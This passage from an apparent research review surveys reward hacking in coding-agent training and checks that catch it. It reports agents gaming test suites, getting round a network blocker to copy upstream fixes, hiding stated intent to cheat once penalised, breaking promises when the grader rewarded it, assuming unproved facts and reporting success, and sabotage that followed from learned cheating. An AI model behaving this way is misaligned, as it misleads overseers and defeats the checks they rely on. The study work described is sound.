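A flaky test that fails regardless of the code adds roughly this kind of noise. A trick that the tests always accept has a different effect, because it gets a reward of 1 every time. Honest work averages 0.38 in the example, and would average only 0.8 even if every program were correct, since the suite rejects a fifth of correct code. Training therefore favours the trick however good the honest work becomes. As the model uses the trick more, the suite's false-accept rate rises towards 1, so the rate measured before training no longer applies.

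Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They built specific errors into the program that checked the answers. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word and still calculated mostly correctly, but it stopped improving because almost every answer now earned full reward. Another version accepted any answer containing "python", and that model wrote Python-like code followed by an invented result.

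Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 86% after clean training, 64% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python". A coding trick that ends the test run early is closer to the "python" case, because the program no longer has to work to pass.

False rejects were much less harmful, even when they followed a pattern. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and then learned normally.

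#### Whether the model finds the trick

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model tries it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied training in which another language model judged the answers, and predicted which of the judge's weaknesses the trained model would exploit first. The predictions were right in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred when they combined how often the model already produced each pattern with how often the judge accepted it. Predictions based only on the judge's false-accept rates were right in just six of those runs.

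All of these cases arose on hard tasks, and the way GRPO weights attempts helps explain why. The algorithm usually takes each reward's difference from the group average and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets a weight of about 0.4. If only one passes, it gets about 2.6. GRPO therefore reinforces a trick that produces the only pass on a hard task seven times as strongly as a pass on an easy one.

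Some models are slow to learn exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to use these exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told the models to look for them.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to, but when not asked, GPT-OSS used them about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%.

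Hu and colleagues got all four of their models to game coding tests, but they had first given the models information about the tricks, either in the prompt or through training documents. Forbidding the tricks in the prompt delayed and reduced the gaming but did not prevent it. When asked, one model could still identify the tricks as reward hacking, but it described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

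Examples of cheating in earlier training data can also make a model more likely to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began hacking within 100 steps.

This is a reason to worry about the wrong fixes that Rajan found in public training data. One patch checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table. Rajan did not test how such examples affected the model trained on them, and a genuine but incomplete fix may teach something quite different from a trick like this one.

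Cheating learned on one kind of task can carry over to others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained models in an environment that allowed cheating and then tested them on the HumanEval exercises. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of reward hacking on those exercises rose from 3% before training to 38% after.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

An ordinary gap in a test suite lets the same bug through every time, so the error doesn't average out as random noise would. But the bug may be specific to one task, unlike a trick that works reliably across tasks.

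In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) ran a controlled experiment on such gaps and chose the main analyses in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks. One group of runs earned rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a separate suite of about 105 tests per task. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, with the same tasks and settings.

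Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but the models ended up almost equally good. On held-out tasks, models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang also audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the stricter ones. About 48% contained real bugs, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the stricter tests or invalid inputs.

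Training did not appear to teach the models these bugs. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow, even in 800-step runs with two other small models. On the task that contributed the most bugs, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on one trick.

This is good evidence that a leaky suite can be fairly harmless, but only under limited conditions. The models were small, and each attempt was one short answer instead of a long session with files and commands. Under either suite, the models improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks. The experiment could rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points, but a loss of that size would be roughly a quarter of the total gain.

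Better tests have helped in other training work. According to Rajan, Arctic-SWE strengthened the tests in three collections of coding-agent tasks and reported training gains. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes using a model to remove tasks whose instructions were unclear or did not match the tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

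A developer with limited time can repair the worst test suites first. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. The results predicted well which tasks would most often reward such false accepts during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 suites would have removed about half of the false accepts.

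### Agents that look up the answer

Coding agents have more ways to exploit a reward than a model that writes one short function. Many training tasks come from public projects whose developers have already fixed the bug, so an agent with network access can find that fix online and copy it. The tests will pass, and the agent learns from the reward to search for fixes.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the agent learned to get around protections against leaks. The Qwen team had removed the usual leaks from each project's local copy, including later changes and the link to the online original. As the agent became more capable, it began restoring the link or using other commands to download the project again. The team didn't want to cut off the network because agents need it to install packages and read documentation.

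Instead, they blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a network tool such as `git` or `curl`, and told the agent what it had done wrong. They read through the agent's runs afterwards and found that this had effectively eliminated the behaviour. Training with the blocker in place still improved the agent's benchmark score, and its average session grew from 50 to 130 turns.

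A fixed rule like this catches only the routes its developers expect. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another model, describes the same problem. In one case, an agent downloaded the latest version of the plotting library Matplotlib to inspect the file it was supposed to repair. The model's developers removed later changes from the project history, added examples of proper conduct to earlier training, and audited runs throughout.

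In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team tried a monitor that could learn new patterns. They first reviewed what agents did during training. Runs in which agents interfered with the test scripts passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Interference may still have helped, because agents may have tried it mostly on tasks they could not solve. Agents retrieved material containing the solution in only 4% of runs, but those runs passed 72% of the time, so retrieval was clearly associated with higher rewards.

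The monitor checked each run's commands, network use and edits, and lowered the reward when it found a forbidden shortcut. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts and added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. A clean pass is a pass where the monitor found no shortcut.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Clean passes, with monitor |
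|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

With the monitor used in training, passes that relied on a shortcut fell on average from 28.57% of runs to 0.56%, while clean passes rose by 20 points. The total pass rate fell, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor.

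The 20-point gain probably overstates how much better the monitored model is at programming. A run doesn't count as a clean pass if the agent looks up a fix it could have written itself, so some of the gain may come from agents no longer taking shortcuts on tasks they could already solve. The same monitor was used in training and in scoring, so an agent that had found a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would have been counted as clean.

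### Learning to follow the grader

An agent can learn a particular trick, or it can learn to work out what earns reward and do that. The second habit is harder to detect, because an agent that has it does good work whenever good work earns reward.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that reasoning models trained on coding tasks often stated in their written reasoning that they intended to game the tests. Penalising models for stating this intention mostly taught them to hide it while they continued to game the tests.

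In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking without relying on the models' stated reasoning. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented documents about what different people and systems prefer.

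For example, the documents for one copy of the model said that the grader (the program that scores the model's work in training) prefers one Python style and that users prefer another. The documents for a second copy said the reverse. If the model follows the grader, each copy should use the style its documents say the grader prefers more often than the other copy does, and less often if the model follows users.

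Later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding evaluations. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed much less during training.

Højmark and colleagues then made the choice more serious. The agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the agent broke its promise:

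| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise far more often than the early one in the first condition, but less often in the second, when it believed the grader was checking for honesty. A developer who tested only the second condition would have thought the late version was more honest. These results come from unfinished versions with false beliefs, so they don't show how often the released o3 broke promises.

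Training a model to game tests seems to strengthen the habit. In a comparison based on one Python style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference before such training and 86 points after it. Kimi K2.5's shift grew less, from 2 points to 15.

#### Why the habit could spread

Developers can reward only what they measure, but training also spreads traits that tend to occur with what they reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study how selection changes a population. A trait becomes more common if attempts that show it tend to earn more reward, even if the reward function ignores it. For example, if correct programs happen to have longer comments, rewarding correctness also lengthens comments. A trait that no attempt shows can't spread this way.

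Following the grader could spread in a similar way. A trick for one test tool helps only where that tool runs, but working out what the grader checks can help on many kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect further training to make models more likely to rely on it.

If they are right, adding more kinds of tasks could make a model less dependent on particular tricks and more inclined to follow the grader, though their experiments did not test this. They also point out that a model that correctly predicts the grader gets the same reward as one that does what its developers intend, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart.

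### From gaming tests to sabotage

Learning to game tests can also change how a model behaves outside coding. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. In the original demonstration, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, examined whether gaming tests could have a similar effect. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through documents or its prompt, and trained it on some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its own models. The model learned to game the tests. In other situations, it then pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about different goals, cooperated with malicious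 users, and tried to sabotage code, including some of the study's own, while working as a coding agent.

The experiment shows that a model that has learned to cheat can do harm beyond writing bad code. It doesn't show how often a model would start cheating on its own, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating. Zhang's small held-out difference is not strong evidence against that wider harm, since those models were rewarded for ordinary bugs and had no obvious way to cheat knowingly. Zhang makes the same distinction and did not test for wider misbehaviour.

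Anthropic then tried ordinary safety training, in which the model learns from human preferences on chat-style requests. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehaviour disappeared in chat-style evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some evaluations in which the model acted as an agent. A developer who checked only chat answers would have missed the problem in the setting where coding agents work.

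#### Telling the model that shortcuts are allowed

A different remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. The developer states in the training prompt that gaming the tests is acceptable, then removes this statement before using the model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced misalignment in Anthropic's experiment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

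Anthropic's explanation is that models learn from ordinary text that cheating goes along with other bad behaviour, so rewarding a model for cheating can make it behave like a generally dishonest character. If the prompt allows the model to game the tests, doing so is no longer a sign of dishonesty, but the model still learns to do it. The developer therefore also has to fix the tests or prevent the model from gaming them.

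The prompt has to permit gaming while the model makes its attempts. Anthropic's researchers also tried editing the prompts of finished runs to say that gaming was allowed, then fine-tuning a model on those runs. This did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, especially when the model acted as an agent.

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed that the remedy can leave a model that misbehaves only under certain prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. The training prompt brought the misbehaviour back, but so did some harmless prompts, including one that called the model "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not cause misbehaviour in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code.

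In another experiment, the same researchers trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. They then used that prompt with questions on other subjects. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 6.3% to 3.1%.

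Anthropic's training used both the model's own attempts and written reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked well there. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and most of their examples were more harmful than gaming a test. Their results show what could go wrong with inoculation, but they don't measure how often it fails in a model like Claude.

Diluting the bad examples left a similar gap. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. The model almost never misbehaved on ordinary test questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A coding prompt may be enough to bring out bad behaviour that a model learned from coding tasks. Developers of coding agents therefore need to look for deception and sabotage during programming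 work as well as in conversation.

Developers can't test every possible prompt, but they may be able to choose likely triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal activity under different prompts. The prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activity closer to that of the original inoculation prompt. Developers with access to the model's internals could use this similarity to decide which prompts to test first.

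## Which independent checks catch what the tests miss?

A developer who doubts an agent's passing tests can look for evidence the agent didn't produce. Another check helps only if it would catch some of the wrong programs that pass those tests.

### What makes a check independent

Engineers who build critical software have long required independent checks. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes technical independence (the checkers form their own view of the system), managerial independence (they answer to different managers than the developers do) and financial independence (they control their own budget). DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires more verification, and more of it done independently, when a failure would have more serious consequences.

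Sion and April adapt these ideas to coding agents. Their version of technical independence covers both context and model, which makes four kinds in all:

- Context: the verifier has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, so it can't pick up a misreading from them.
- Model: the verifier runs on a different model, which may have different blind spots.
- Control: the builder's own loop can't start, configure or stop the verifier.
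- Incentive: nobody rewards the verifier for a pass.

A check can be independent in some ways but not others. If a coding agent launches a second agent to review its work, the reviewer has a fresh context. But the first agent writes the reviewer's instructions and decides when to stop asking for reviews, so it still controls the review.

### A verifier with a fresh context

Sion and April tested independence of context and of model in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room booking, and one for equipment loans. For each service, the model received ten requirements in prose and a few visible tests, wrote its own tests, and revised its program for up to five rounds.

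A verifier then wrote more tests in two phases. In the first, it saw only the specification and the name of the class to test. Once the researchers had frozen those tests, the verifier could read the program and add others, including tests for up to six surviving mutants. When a test failed, the builder received the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement it violated. The builder never saw the test code, which made it harder to fit the program to the tests.

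Sion and April compared the test suites using 46 faulty programs. Each was the reference program with one small edit that the visible tests missed and the held-out tests caught. They wrote 14 of the faults, and two models not otherwise part of the study wrote the other 32. There were five runs per service.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Extra tokens per run | Correct programs blocked (of 15) |
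|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | none | 0 |
| Same model, specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 | 6 |
| Same model, specification and code | 93.7% | 76,000 | 6 |
| Same model, both phases | 95.4% | 126,000 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 70,000 | 0 |

The two-phase verifier, which used the same model as the builder, detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and 34 equally often (*p* = 0.006). One of the faults concerned idempotency keys, labels that stop a retried payment from going through twice. The specification links each key to a user, but the faulty program linked it to a login session. The builder had implemented this rule correctly but never tested it. In ten chances to catch this fault or a similar one, the builder's tests caught none and the two-phase verifier caught six.

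The specification-only phase also exposed gaps in the specification. Verifiers raised at least one open question in 91% of these runs, such as whether an empty idempotency key is valid. Neither the builder nor the verifier that saw the code from the start ever raised that question.

That second verifier still detected slightly more faults than the one that saw only the specification. This doesn't contradict Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that models write worse tests after seeing faulty code, because the builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs and so couldn't mislead the verifier. Because those programs contained no real mistakes, the study could measure only how well each suite would catch planted ones, not how many of an agent's real mistakes a verifier would catch.

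Using another provider's model did not help. GPT-5.5 detected no more faults than the builder's own tests, and it detected 13 faults less often than the same-model verifier did. Because the study used only one pair of models, its results can't separate the effect of a different provider from that of a less thorough tester.

The last column of the table shows the main drawback of independent checks. Every program was correct, so every block was a mistake. The original count for the two-phase verifier was higher, at 14 of 15, because the researchers' harness called every test function without arguments. Tests that needed arguments crashed on any program, and these made up 282 of the 323 tests first counted as invalid. In one run, the builder identified the problem and refused to change its code. After the researchers ran those tests properly, 8 blocks remained. Only 0.7% of the two-phase verifier's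 tests had a wrong oracle, but one bad test is enough to block a program.

*SpecGuardBench* (2026) has larger numbers on the same trade-off. Agents wrote checks for 291 separate requirements. Each requirement had at least one valid alternative implementation, to catch checks that were too strict. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detection rate, 81.8%, but a false-alarm rate of 23.0%. GLM-5.3 had the lowest false-alarm rate, 15.1%, and detected 74.2%. The average cost ranged from $0.43 to $1.79 per requirement. If Codex's rates held for a developer's own project, correct code would be about 4.2 times as likely to pass its checks as incorrect code (0.77/0.182). A pass would then raise a prior probability of 0.6 that the code is correct to 0.86.

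### Held-out tests

Held-out tests take few resources to run and can reveal missing features and lookup tables, as they did in SpecBench. They can't reveal a mistake in the specification they're based on, and they can fail a program for behavior the specification doesn't cover. In a pilot by Sion and April on 20 short exercises, only one program failed the held-out tests, and it failed on a negative input that the specification didn't cover.

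Held-out tests also become less reliable when an agent can retry against them. Suppose a suite accepts 20% of wrong programs, and an agent that has misunderstood the task keeps submitting different wrong programs until one passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. Real attempts resemble one another, so a wrong program usually takes longer to pass, but an agent that learns why it failed may need fewer attempts.

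Developers can make a held-out suite less reliable without showing it to any agent. If they try twenty prompts and keep the one with the best held-out score, they have selected for that suite just as an agent would. Counterexamples like Sion and April's also make the suite less reliable, though each one reveals only a single case. Developers can slow this decline by using the suite rarely and replacing any test whose content has leaked. For an important release, it's worth keeping a separate suite that nobody has used to choose or repair anything.

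### Testing with generated inputs

Writing held-out tests by hand takes time, and each one covers a single case. Properties, metamorphic relations and reference programs can check outputs for thousands of generated inputs. They can catch, for example, an agent's `my_sort` function that puts numbers in order but drops duplicates, so that `[3, 1, 3]` becomes `[1, 3]`.

Here is a property-based test of it:

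```python
for xs in random_lists():
    assert is_in_order(my_sort(xs))
```

A metamorphic test compares two runs:

```python
for xs in random_lists():
    assert my_sort(xs) == my_sort(list(reversed(xs)))
```

A differential test uses Python's `sorted` as the reference:

```python
for xs in random_lists():
    assert my_sort(xs) == sorted(xs)
```

The faulty function passes the first two checks because its output is always in order and doesn't depend on the order of the input. Testing a better property, that the output is as long as the input, would catch the fault. The comparison with Python's `sorted` catches it too, but only on a list that contains a duplicate. If each list has ten numbers drawn from 1 to 1,000,000, there is only about a 4% chance that any of a thousand lists contains a duplicate. If the numbers are drawn from 1 to 10, nearly every list does.

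Differential testing needs a trustworthy reference, but someone building a new program may have only a second agent's attempt, which may add little. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so comparing them would probably reveal nothing.

Two programs can also disagree when neither is clearly wrong. In the same experiment, some of Gemini's programs measured the outer angle between two lines where the reference measured the inner one. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification allows a small tolerance when comparing numbers, which made the results differ near the threshold. A person has to decide what the specification should mean in such cases.

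### AI judges

A language model acting as a judge can read the whole record of an agent's work and notice things that tests don't check for, such as a deleted assertion. But judges missed many of the gamed passes on ImpossibleBench's larger tasks and wrongly approved many of the repaired tests in Rajan's audit. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether judges do better when they can compare several records.

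The TRACE benchmark contains 517 invented coding sessions. Of these, 249 are honest, and the rest contain 54 kinds of reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and software engineers reviewed them. Judges saw the sessions one at a time or in groups of five or ten. The score, macro F1, averages how well a judge identifies hacked sessions and how well it identifies honest ones.

GPT-5.2 was the best judge, scoring 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups. A coin flip would score about 50% on an evenly split set, so the single-session result is very poor. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest agent as cheating, but it missed many hacks. It gained 34 points when given sessions in groups of ten.

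Comparison probably helps because a shortcut looks odd beside ordinary work. Judges were also better at naming the kind of hack when 90% of the attempts in the group contained no hacks than when 25% did not. The method suits reinforcement learning, which already produces several attempts at each task, but it may work less well once most of those attempts use the same trick. A developer with a single session would have to supply others for comparison and pay for the judge to read them all.

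Deshpande and colleagues also read the judges' reasoning. Judges often excused a hack because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had openly admitted taking a shortcut. They also dismissed some hacks as ordinary poor engineering. Hiding the agent's explanations and the user's replies from the judge might prevent some of these errors, but the study did not test this.

### Human review

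People who know a project can judge whether a change belongs in it, which involves much more than most tests check. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by models released between 2024 and late 2025. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) All but 31 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they didn't know who had written each patch.

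The maintainers accepted 68% of those human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject acceptable work by agents as often as acceptable work by people.

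Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others were only too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejections don't show that half of the passing patches were wrong. On the same benchmark, with newer models, TestJack refuted just 7.6% of passes. The agents also had no chance to respond to a review and try again, as human developers normally would.

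The 68% figure also measures how noisy human review is, since maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. Agents also write code faster than people can review it. Sion and April suggest that people instead review a "Verification Contract", which lists what someone must demonstrate before release. For the requirement that users can read only their own documents, the contract might require tests of direct access, search and export, and require that the tests kill every mutant of the access checks. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code. Their experiment gave verifiers the specification directly, so it didn't test whether people review contracts well.

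### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. The developer writes a formal specification, which usually says what the program may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its output. A tool such as Dafny turns the program and specification into logical statements, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. In Lean, another such tool, the agent can write the proof itself, and a small trusted program checks each step.

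The proof says nothing about whether the specification is right. The program below is supposed to return the largest number in a list. Its specification, on the line that begins with `ensures`, says only that the result is not negative:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, which returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. A proper specification would require the result to be in the list and no element to be larger than it. The example is adapted from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much verified code has a meaningful specification.

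Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs for the HumanEval exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had checked basic properties such as termination but not whether the programs give the right answers. In their own system, every program has to satisfy a separately written specification, but 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of Rust tasks. Most of these failures probably come from weak specifications, but errors in the tests or in the translation to Rust could cause some of them.

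#### Can agents write the proofs?

Automated formal verification usually succeeds on small programs, but whole projects are harder. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in the benchmark DafnyBench. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write both the code and the Lean proofs for 43 projects with formal specifications. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. It had 90 minutes for each project, and more recent models may do better.

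Agents can game a prover as well as a test suite. Ye and colleagues' grader copies the agent's work into a fresh project and allows only approved assumptions. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved, 14% had attempted proofs that the grader rejected for cheating, for example by introducing an assumption that made the proof trivial.

#### Can agents write the specifications?

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had agents turn 581 programming-contest problems into formal specifications for Rust. In one example, a program must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the correct answer is position 1, counting from zero. A specification that accepts any position holding a 20 is too weak, because a program could then return 3. One that requires each number to be larger than the last is too strict, because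 it rejects this list as input.

Agarwal and colleagues judged the agents' specifications by running them as ordinary code on the contests' tests and on inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so on 51% to 58%. A language-model judge missed 26% of the failures that these tests found. Success rates fell as the researchers added tests, so even 77.8% may be too high.

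People also make mistakes in formal specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three agents audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small Lean problems with handwritten specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The best agent completed the whole process, from prose to proved program, on 96.2% of the problems whose specification and other given material were sound. For small programs, the specification is therefore a bigger concern than the proof.

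Proofs can help find some of these errors. In Vero, an agent may prove that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. These proofs exposed mistakes that manual review had missed. They can't expose a specification that requires too little, like the one for `Max`, because a program can easily satisfy it.

#### What the proofs missed in practice

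*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the most ambitious use of proof by coding agents in this group. Codex and Claude Code wrote security software in a language designed for verification, and the prover established 49,280 statements about it. For a few components, such as the AES cipher, the proofs show that the code computes the right function, but for most of the rest they show only that certain run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, can't occur.

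One component was a client for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The client has to derive encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, but the agent swapped two of them. The proofs all succeeded because none concerned the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, also worked, but the first encrypted message failed.

In another component, the agent encoded messages correctly for the smallest key size but incorrectly for the larger ones. The proofs succeeded again, and the code passed the published tests for the smallest size. The tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

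Philipp also caught an agent telling the prover to assume facts it could not prove, then reporting success. After the instructions banned this, agents excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. Some code has to be excluded, so a person has to review those choices.

The work took little supervision considering how much the proofs covered. In the one example Philipp gives, a component took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer's version.

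### Which errors do the checks share?

A second check can catch the errors of the first but, as with overlapping tests, only where the two fail differently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both fail together. If two checks have false-accept rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

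P(both accept | wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two checks each accept 30% of wrong programs. If their errors were independent, both would accept 9% of wrong programs. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 16.6%. Replacing one check with an equally good one from a different family of models might lower the correlation to 0.26, which reduces the figure to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one check's false-accept rate reduces it to 10.4%. In this example, halving one check's false-accept rate helps more than switching to a different model family.

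Those correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, in which 15 open-weight models judged short claims. The researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These results fit Sion and April's finding that a verifier from another provider added nothing, although the models here were not judging code.

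Adding judges has a limited effect, as it did in Iyengar's tests on maths answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models classified pieces of text, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set. In TRACE, the three best judges, each from a different company, agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as one model agreed with itself when asked again (90.1%).

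It's unclear whether models' errors overlap more or less as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with each other more often when they are both wrong. But in code, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. In their experiment too, though, failures overlapped more on edge cases, where a developer most needs a second opinion.

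Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two judges about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they share an error. A developer could similarly ask two judges whether a program meets a requirement and, in a separate question, whether it violates that requirement. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses those where both judges consistently believe the same wrong thing.

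Checks of different types can also share errors, depending on what they rely on:

| Where the error lies | Checks that can all miss it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The prose specification asks for the wrong thing | Held-out tests, AI judges and proofs based on it | The people who will use the program |
| Models tend to misread the specification in the same way | Tests, properties, formal specifications and judgments written by models | An older implementation or a person who knows the subject |
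| The agent's explanation is persuasive but wrong | AI judges and human reviewers who read it | Running the program on new inputs |
| The compiler or the machine is at fault | Proofs about the source code | Testing the finished program where it will run |

The SSH mistake belongs in the second row, although the specification in that case was a published standard. The agent wrote both the code and the formal claims about it, and no claim covered the order of the values. OpenSSH exposed the mistake because other people had written it from the same standard before the agent existed. When a new program has no such counterpart, the closest substitute is usually a few worked examples that the user wrote before the agent started.

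## How should an agent weigh a test result and act on it?

A user's examples are good evidence of what a program should do, unless one contradicts the request. Suppose a user asks for the Gregorian leap-year rule and supplies a test file containing `assert is_leap(1900) == True`. No program can satisfy both, because 1900 is not a leap year under that rule, so the agent has to follow one or ask the user which is right.

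### Tests or request?

In test-driven development, a developer writes a test that fails, then just enough code to make it pass. On this view the tests are the specification, so if a test expects 1900 to be a leap year, the agent should write code that treats it as one. A test is more exact than a sentence, and an odd expected value may be deliberate. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year to stay compatible with Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet program that did the same. In a project that reads Excel dates, an agent that "corrected" this test could introduce a bug.

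The opposing view is that the user's request defines correct behavior, and a test is only evidence of whether the program meets that request. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench support this view, since many of the audited tests reject valid solutions. But an agent that misreads the request will think a correct test is wrong. Asking the user avoids both the risk of trusting a bad test and the risk of rejecting a good one, but it interrupts the user.

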